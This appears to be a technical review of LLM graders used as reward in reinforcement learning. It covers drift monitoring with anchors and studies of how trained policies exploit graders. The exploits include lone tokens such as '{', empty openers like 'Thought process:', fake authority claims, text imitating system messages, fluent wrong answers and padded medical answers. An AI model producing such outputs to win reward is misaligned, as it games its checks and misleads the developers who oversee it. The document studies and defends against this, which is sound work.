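The first step is to choose the anchor responses, which should resemble the ones the grader will score, because Mistral-Small 3.2 worked on code but failed on proposals. They should include both known good and known bad examples. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random without regard to quality, 62% of the draws couldn't test whether the grader separated good from bad. For GRPO, it would make sense to include several responses to the same prompt, since the algorithm only compares responses within a group. The developer should keep the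 anchors and their labels out of the training data.

Next, the current grader scores every anchor several times. The average becomes the baseline, and the variation between repeats shows how much scores can be expected to move by chance. The developer then rescores the same anchors on a schedule, and also after any alarm from an identity probe and before adopting a new grader version.

Even a small set of anchors can reveal a change in the grader if each anchor is compared with its own earlier score. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, took about 100 essays. The change in individual essays' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so the average change across 20 essays had a standard error of 10 to 23 points, about as large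 as the Opus shift.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls before a new version scores anything important. It asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader still distinguish good from bad? | More than half the scores are identical, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is under 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
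| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself | Rescore everything or keep the old grader |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Recalibrate |

These thresholds were chosen after data from the three open pairs had been seen, so the useful tests are on later pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42. In both cases the audit found a working grader that needed recalibration. When the two GPT versions scored 220 more proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, larger than on the anchors. The versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

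Those tests applied only the first and third questions in the table. The GPT pair would have failed the second, because the two versions' rankings of the anchors agreed with each other at 0.85, less than each version agreed with itself (0.89 and 0.92). All three open pairs would also have failed it, including the Qwen pair, whose change Zhang and Yang regard as mainly a shift of origin. The second question probably needs a margin, or almost every upgrade will lead to full rescoring.

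### Deciding whether the policy or the grader moved

When average scores change during monitoring, the responses or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* distinguishes these causes with a set of human-labelled anchors. A change in the responses can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move, the grader has changed. The paper is about monitoring a finished product, but the same method could also work for a policy in training.

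The main version uses 200 anchors. At the start, the grader scores all of them, and the program records the average gap between its scores and the human labels. After every fifth new response, the current grader rescores one anchor chosen at random. The program treats each result as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each time:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap))

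The program sets the size of the bet, λ, using only earlier results. This formula detects a stricter grader, and the same formula with the sign reversed detects a more lenient one. With five grading criteria, the program raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100. If λ were 1 and every anchor showed a difference of 0.05, the stake would reach 100 after 95 anchors.

If the grader hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the developer checks. Ordinary tests don't have this limit, and a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

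The program uses a second set of bets on the ordinary scores to detect a fall in product quality. It attributes the change to the product if only this product alarm goes off, and to the grader if only the anchor alarm does. If both go off, it attributes the change to the grader unless the anchor alarm came later than the product alarm by more than a set period, called the guard window. The length of this window matters because a stricter grader also lowers the ordinary scores and may set off the product alarm first.

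*Who Drifted* simulated a grader replacement on streams of assistant responses and summaries, built from real grader scores. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash set off the anchor alarm in all 60 runs with assistant responses and 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after 500 to 550 new items. The program never attributed the change to the product, but this was easy to get right because Flash was more lenient and the second alarm responds only to falling scores. The paper calls the replacement a silent version bump, although Flash is a different tier of model from Pro.

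A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the ordinary scores as well. With a guard window of 300 items, the program correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. Spending less on anchors can make these attributions unreliable. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the program attributed an artificial change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

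The delay would be acceptable in training, because if each step produces 512 responses, an alarm after 500 items would come within about one step. The second alarm would need more adaptation. Developers expect a policy's scores to rise, so they could mistake a more lenient grader for progress. The policy also changes at every step, and when both the policy and the grader have changed, the program reports only the grader's change.

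The anchors can also become outdated. People's standards may shift. A policy may also start writing in a style that none of the anchors use, and a change in how the grader scores that style would then go unnoticed. Nor can the anchors reveal exploitation, because if a policy learns to flatter an unchanged grader, its reward rises while the anchor scores stay the same.

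## How training finds a grader's errors

A frozen grader keeps its errors for the whole run, but GRPO trains only on the policy's own responses. It can therefore reinforce a flawed response only if the policy writes it and the grader accepts it. Even an error the grader would make every time has no effect on training if the policy never triggers it.

A result from Huang and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with each of two graders. One was a small off-the-shelf model, which improved their results, and the other was the same model after further training for the job. On a fixed test, the further-trained grader recognized 62% of the correct answers that a checking program had rejected, compared with 49% for the original, and it was also less likely to accept a wrong answer. But after about 450 training iterations with this grader, rewards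 surged while real correctness, measured using GPT-4o as the reference, fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single "{" or long runs of gibberish. Training with the original grader showed no such surge, even though that grader also accepted many of these answers when the researchers fed them in directly. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original grader's weaknesses.

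### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin propose a more exact explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They call the share of responses in which the policy produces a flawed pattern its propensity, p. The grader's false-positive rate for that pattern, FPR, is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. If the policy writes N responses at each training step, about N × p of them contain the pattern, and the grader rewards a fraction FPR of those. The product is the pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect per step at the start of training:

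exposure = N × p × FPR

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step and has three bad habits.

| Response | Share of responses | Accepted by the grader | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone "{" | 0.2% | 90% | 0.46 |
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.07 |
| The words "Thought process:" and nothing else | 4% | 10% | 1.02 |

The bare claim earns about three rewards per step, while "{" earns one every two steps. Each reward makes a habit slightly more common, which brings in more rewards, so the bare claim's early lead grows. In the runs that Lyu and colleagues trained, exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. By that rule, exploitation of the bare claim would begin at about step 90, while "{" would need about 600 steps and so would never become a problem in a run of 300. A developer who tested only the grader would miss this and worry most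 about "{", and one who looked only at the policy's output would worry about "Thought process:".

### Thirty-six runs with planted errors

This is hard to test on a small policy because it hardly ever produces such patterns by itself. Lyu and colleagues listed 14 known kinds and found only 19 examples in 174,760 responses from their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even a grader that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03.

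The researchers therefore planted the patterns before the reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. A pattern that was rare in one version was common in another, but any given grader accepted it equally often in both. This separates the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

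The policy then trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, against one of seven graders that could see the reference answer. The grader's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on 100 other problems with a rule-based gold check. For each pattern, they tracked the share of responses that contained it and were wrong but passed the grader. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

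Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

The false-positive rate still helped predict which patterns would be exploited at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four main graders, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate. The figure for the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was only 38%, which is worse than chance. A developer who chooses a grader by its accuracy on a fixed test may therefore learn nothing about how exploitable it will be in training.

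The result of 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs started from only three versions of the policy. Six further runs, each from its own starting point, are stronger evidence. In these, the researchers planted two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern and a single factor favoured the other. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that exposure favoured. The timing rule was less accurate. Exploitation occurred at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though this was within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

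The study included both graders from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The further-trained grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. When both graded the same three versions of the policy on hard problems, the policy exploited the further-trained grader all three times and the original once. On this account, the original grader escaped exploitation in the earlier work because it rewarded the flawed answers too rarely for them to spread.

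### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation came from runs on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None came from runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the difference, since some patterns on easy problems stayed flat at exposures of up to 9.4, while the lowest exposure at which any pattern rose sharply in the main runs was 1.92.

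The explanation lies in how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, and the grader accepts a share q of a group of eight. The advantage of each accepted response is then

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

using the standard deviation that divides by seven.

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
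| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard problem, a flawed response that the grader accepts is often the only one in its group to pass, so it gets a large advantage. If the grader rejects it, the penalty is small because nearly every other response failed too. On an easy problem, most other responses pass, so acceptance earns little and rejection brings a large penalty. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones, which made the advantage of an accepted flawed response about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

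A pattern also has to pass more often than the average response in its group, or GRPO will push the policy away from it. The average advantage of a pattern is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the grader accepts a pattern 60% of the time, this quantity is +1.0 on hard problems with q at 0.20, but −0.08 on easy problems with q at 0.64. When the policy can already solve most problems, solving them earns more reward than the exploit. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity and got a somewhat better predictor than exposure, mainly because it correctly gave low scores to the high-exposure patterns on easy problems.

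Dr. GRPO would shrink the difference but not remove it. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − q, or about 0.8 on the hard problems and 0.35 on the easy ones. The comparison calls for caution because the two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources. The difference in acceptance rates remained within a single source, but the researchers didn't train on single-source sets.

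Work on programming tasks supports the same conclusion. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which a program, not a grader model, gave full marks for either a real solution or a built-in shortcut, such as writing one's own test function. It recorded when at least half of the responses first used the shortcut. This happened earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came together late in the run, when few correct solutions competed with the shortcut. Sampling more responses per problem could also make it happen earlier. Using a simulator to choose better orders delayed it by 97% on average.

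In their results, a policy that used the shortcut more often before training sometimes took longer to be dominated by it, and the shortcut could take over the same policy early or late depending on the order of problems and the learning rate. Exposure measured before training therefore seems better suited to ranking the patterns within one planned run than to predicting when exploitation will start under a different training recipe. When Wang and colleagues added known biases to a rubric grader, the onset also varied substantially between biases, and they linked this to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

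### Later takeovers

A later exploit can replace the first one. In one of the two-pattern runs, the grader accepted a boastful claim of correctness on 61% of problems and a fake explanation on 90%. The boast was much more common at the start, so it had the higher exposure and began to increase rapidly at step 50. The fake explanation did the same at step 70 and had replaced the boast by step 300.

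Average advantage explains why the fake explanation overtook the boast. Early in the run, the grader accepted about a fifth of all responses. Both patterns were accepted far more often than that, and the boast was rewarded more often because it was more common. Once the boast filled most groups, the share of accepted responses rose towards the boast's own acceptance rate of 61%, so its expected advantage fell to about zero. A fake explanation in the same group, with a 90% acceptance rate, would still have an expected advantage of (0.90 − 0.61) / √(0.61 × 0.39), or about +0.6.

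Exposure determines which pattern spreads first, and the false-positive rate then determines which can displace it. In all six runs with a second exploit, the grader accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. But a pattern can take over only if the policy is still producing it. In a twin of the run above, the policy had stopped producing the fake explanation by the time it would have had the advantage, so the boast was not displaced. Lyu and colleagues also found that blocking the leading pattern let another take over. An error that the grader nearly always makes is therefore worth fixing even when its exposure is low.

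These results come from one small policy trained for 300 steps, with patterns that the researchers planted. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary data, and the control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues' larger policy did find "{" and gibberish without any planting, so the patterns are not artificial, but nobody measured beforehand how likely that policy was to produce them.

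An audit of exposure also covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for, and it can easily miss rare ones. The 174,760 responses contained 19 natural examples, or about one in 9,000. A sample of 4,000 responses, the size used to measure propensity in the main runs, would probably contain none.

### Fluent wrong answers

A grader without a reference answer can accept a wrong solution that reads well. Haosen Wang studied this error in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The grader saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. It didn't reason first, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and grader, with two to four runs of each.

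The graders accepted more and more answers to problems that the policy hadn't trained on, in all 11 combinations where Wang logged this. The policies' accuracy on those problems stayed flat or fell. These are some of the results over the first 150 steps:

| Grader | Policy | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
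| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

No combination's average accuracy ever rose more than four percentage points above its starting value. To test whether the policies had little left to learn in so short a run, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the grader's reward caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the grader may not have caused its flat accuracy.

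A developer watching the training data could easily have missed the problem, because accuracy on the sampled training answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these rises and found that the policy had mostly become less random. Its samples at temperature 1 increasingly matched its answers at temperature 0, which were no more accurate than before. The same thing happened when the correct answers determined the reward, so the rise comes from the training method and is not a sign of exploitation.

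The accepted errors were mostly mistakes in working through a problem, unlike a lone "{". In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The seven-billion-parameter grader still scored the answer 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 accepted answers chosen for close reading, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In nearly every combination, the wrong answers that passed were shorter than those that failed, so the policies weren't padding their answers.

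Wang didn't need to plant anything, partly because the grader already rewarded many errors. At the start of training, the smaller policy got about three-quarters of its problems wrong, and the three-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted 27% of its wrong answers. With 64 responses per step, that is about 13 rewarded errors per step. The comparison with the planted strings is loose, because "wrong but plausible" covers many habits rather than a single pattern, but rewarded errors were clearly much more common here.

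Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same divergence when a model graded its own answers. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered GSM8K problems in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its own answers to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by three points.

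Zhou also points out that if a policy's true accuracy is a, the grader's acceptance rate can exceed it by at most 1 − a, because a grader can't accept more than 100% of answers. This limit is higher on hard tasks, which is a second reason they are riskier. At 20% accuracy, the gap could reach 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason before answering and started at 84% accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the gap was about 9.

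### The rise-then-fall curve

Researchers first studied this problem in scalar reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained policies against a small model and tracked how the large model scored the policies' responses.

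The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the distance from the starting policy, is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and returns to its starting level at about 12.2. β was smaller for larger reward models, so a policy could improve for longer before it declined. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), others have since found the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

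In Wang's results, accuracy fell without first rising detectably, so the first half of this curve is missing. One likely reason is that the policies could exploit the graders from the start, since the graders accepted 16% to 56% of the policies' wrong answers before the first update. Gao and colleagues had trained their reward models to imitate the gold standard on the policy's own kind of responses, so the two mostly agreed until the policy had moved some distance from its starting point. Wang's graders had no such training. The policies also had little accuracy to gain, judging by the small improvement when correct answers were the reward.

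Performance can still rise and then fall with a grader model when the model being trained has more to learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite, kept frozen, as its grader. Accuracy rose from a little under 67% to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. In Huang and colleagues' run, training appeared normal for a long time and then suddenly collapsed, as one would expect if a rare pattern has to accumulate rewards before it spreads.

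If the curve rises and then falls, a developer can save a good policy by stopping at the peak, but Kenton and colleagues note that locating the peak requires correct answers to check against. Most of Wang's combinations had no peak worth stopping at.

### The grader's skill or its gap to the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a grader easy to exploit. One explanation is the capability gap between the grader and the policy it grades. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and exploitation came faster when they weakened their grader further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The other explanation is that the speed of exploitation depends on the grader's own skill, regardless of what it is grading. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because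 weakening a grader lowers its skill and changes the gap at the same time.

If the gap between the policy and the grader is decisive, a grader that works well today will become unsafe as the policy improves, even if the grader stays the same. If the grader's own skill is decisive, a developer could test the grader once and expect the result to hold for stronger policies.

Wang tried to separate the effect of the grader's skill from that of the gap between grader and policy by comparing combinations for which the two measures predict opposite results. Skill is the grader's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The gap compares that AUC with the policy's accuracy on a logarithmic scale. The "fooled fraction" is how far the grader's rate of accepting wrong answers has moved from its starting level towards 100%.

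| Policy and grader | Grader's lead over the policy | Grader's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B grader | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B grader | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B grader | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B grader | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, training exploited the grader with the larger gap sooner, 3.5 times sooner in the first pair and about twice as soon in the second. If the gap determined how quickly a grader was exploited, that grader should have lasted at least as long as the other. Across all 12 combinations, graders with a higher AUC were also exploited less severely by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 between AUC and severity.

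This favours the grader's own skill, but 12 combinations and two policies are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, for either speed or depth. The comparison also barely tests the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind, since the grader was at least as large as the policy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception, a grader with 0.6 billion parameters paired with the larger policy, showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved the problems almost as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%) and belonged to a different model family. Family clearly matters, because among graders with seven or eight billion parameters, the final fooled fraction with the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

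Holding the grader fixed and changing the policy is a cleaner way to look for a gap effect. Gao and colleagues did this with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point in both. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports mixed results in creative writing, using a larger model trained on readers' votes as the gold check. Against a four-billion-parameter grader that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, larger policies peaked earlier, as the gap account predicts. The largest, with eight billion parameters, peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the four-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of the run, at around step 460. But against a grader of the same size that gave only a verdict, larger policies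 wrote better stories according to the gold check.

In the same study, more accurate graders did not always produce better policies, which makes a grader's "skill" harder to define. The reasoning graders agreed with the gold check more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only graders produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. In another experiment, a grader saved partway through its own training, when it was 79% accurate, produced a better policy than the final version, which was 82% accurate. Both findings depend on a gold check that was also a verdict-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is close to even.

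This, together with Huang and colleagues' more accurate but more exploitable grader, suggests that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor measure of the skill a grader needs, which is rejecting the errors the policy is likely to make. Those errors change during training. Wang's AUC came closer to measuring this skill because it used each policy's own answers, but only those from before training. To settle the dispute, Wang proposes adding a grader smaller than the policy and from the same model family, which would at least remove family as an explanation.

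## Exploits of graders that check an answer against a reference

Grading an answer is easier with a reference than without one, because the grader only has to compare two answers. Even so, policies have learned to pass such graders with responses that contain no answer.

### Near-empty responses

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B comparing each response with the reference answer and outputting YES or NO. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openings without a solution. The grader accepted about 90% of these responses. The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was too weak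 to prevent the collapse.

The reward does not discourage a policy from exploiting the grader's errors, because the training objective treats wrong answers that the grader accepts the same as correct ones, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. A policy that solves 60% of its problems receives less reward than one that writes an opening phrase the grader accepts 90% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve graders on ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. They paired each string with thousands of questions from five benchmarks. They prompted the general-purpose models to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive.

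| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Acceptance rates varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the strings on 0.7% of questions from a set covering many subjects, but on 28% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-4o accepted them on 3.6% of AIME problems, but on 21.5% of primary-school word problems. A developer who tested a grader on only one kind of question could easily miss the vulnerability.

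### Leaving the question out of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. It might explain why false positives among the Qwen2.5 models were low at 7 to 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest strings, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's.

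To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the grader received only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on the word problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH, a set of harder problems. It fell only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions, where graders often need the question to decide whether two long answers mean the same thing.

This probably explains much of the difference from Huang and colleagues, who tested graders on 13 kinds of worthless answer and found that the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of only 1.2%. Their prompt for untrained graders left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsense. They also used different strings, so the comparison isn't exact. But the same model seems to have been highly vulnerable with one prompt and barely vulnerable with another, so a false-positive rate applies to a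 whole grader configuration, including the prompt.

Letting the grader reason before it gives a verdict is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Training the grader to reject worthless answers worked much better. The researchers cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them all NO and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A seven-billion-parameter grader trained on this mixture accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time, although none was in the added data. It agreed with human graders almost exactly as well as a grader trained without the extra examples. However, the tests used only fixed strings, and a policy in training might find something else that passes.

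### Why a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues' further-trained grader was more accurate than the original, yet it was the one their policy exploited with "{" and gibberish. In one recorded case, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was "{". In its reasoning, the grader supplied the missing number, describing the answer as a set containing the single element 0.3, and accepted that set as equivalent to 0.3. In another case, it restated the task and then judged a long string of random characters equivalent to 2,039,191 without comparing the two.

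An accuracy test can miss this because it weights each kind of error by how often it appears in the test. If one response in 10,000 is a lone bracket, a grader that accepts every lone bracket loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The grader's training had the same gap, because Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's, all on a strong model's attempts at real problems. The training could therefore make the grader better at comparing 90° with 0.5π but worse at rejecting answers that no serious solver would give.

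The tests with worthless answers suggest that this happened:

| Worthless answer | Original grader accepted | Further-trained grader accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text imitating a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| A claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| A lone symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

However, the further-trained grader also used a different prompt, which included the question. Given what Zhao and colleagues found about removing the question, part of the increase may come from the prompt rather than the training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared the same two graders with the same two prompts, so it can't separate the effects of the prompt and the training either.

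A more accurate grader isn't always easier to exploit. General-Verifier was the most accurate grader in Huang and colleagues' tests of ordinary answers, and they saw no exploitation when they trained with it. In all these runs, the grader re-examined only the answers that a checking program had rejected. The table gives each policy's best score during its run.

| Training data (test) | Program alone | With the exploited grader | With General-Verifier |
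|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics average) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics average) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA-Diamond, science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On the science data, the exploited grader's reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps, and the policy never exceeded the 36.4 it had scored before training. General-Verifier was also vulnerable, accepting "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of AIME problems in Zhao and colleagues' test. Such responses may have been too rare in Huang and colleagues' runs to reveal this weakness.

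The safest grader in these tests was xVerify, which outputs a verdict without reasoning first. Its three-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of the worthless answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify for 550 steps, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o. They suggest that a grader with no written reasoning gives a policy less to manipulate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Qwen graders in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered only YES or NO, and several accepted most of the strings. Training the grader specifically to give verdicts probably matters more.

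### Padding in OpenAI's medical example

In OpenAI's guide *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 23, 2025), a stronger policy exploited a stronger grader, this time with responses that contained real medical content. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o4-mini on 100 questions about patients and kept another 100 for testing. It instructed the policy to reply with exactly one phrase, the most likely outcome or phenomenon.

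OpenAI first computed the reward with a string-matching program, but the reward didn't rise. It then switched to a grader, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 at temperature 0, prompted to add up points. The table applies those points to two answers for which the reference is "acute rheumatic fever". The short answer is identical to the reference. The padded answer, which the policy gave after a later run, adds the infection that caused the fever and the immune mechanism behind it.

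| Rule in the first prompt | Points | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 | Yes | Arguable |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 | Arguable | Yes |
| Same disease family | +0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Some words in common | +0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 | No | No |
| Total | | 0.65 or 1.00 | 0.85 or 1.00 |

Padding a perfect short answer raises its score from 0.65 to at least 0.85 if the grader doesn't count a phrase as its own synonym. If the grader does, the unpadded answer already scores 1.00, so padding gains nothing and may lose the points for an exact match.

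Padding increases the reward more reliably when the policy is unsure. Suppose the policy gives three unrelated diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Naming only the first scores at most 1.00 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of at most 0.50. Naming all three always includes the right one and could score 0.85 every time. No rule subtracts points for extra material, and the penalty for an unrelated answer has no effect because the score can't go below 0.

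The grader also couldn't enforce the one-phrase instruction, because OpenAI had given that instruction only to the policy. The grader received the reference and the answer, but not the question or the policy's instructions.

The policy began to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and complete treatment plans. When the reference answer was just aspirin, it specified a chewable 325 mg dose and added nitroglycerin. Scores sometimes jumped by 20 to 30 percentage points, which OpenAI says did not reflect better clinical accuracy. OpenAI had checked the grader beforehand by having o3 review whether better answers got higher scores, but those answers came from the untrained policy, which had not yet learned to pad.

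### The rewritten prompt and the reported gain

OpenAI kept the same grader model and replaced the prompt. The new one assigns each answer to a single level of clinical similarity:

| Level | Relation to the reference | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept with a harmless difference in a modifier | 0.85 |
| 3 | Same family but wrong subtype | 0.45 |
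| 4 | Same organ system but a different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| 5 | Partly similar mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0 |

Unrelated answers score 0, and the formula for the rest is:

score = 0.9 × value of the level + 0.1 × text similarity − 0.05 if an important word such as "acute" is missing

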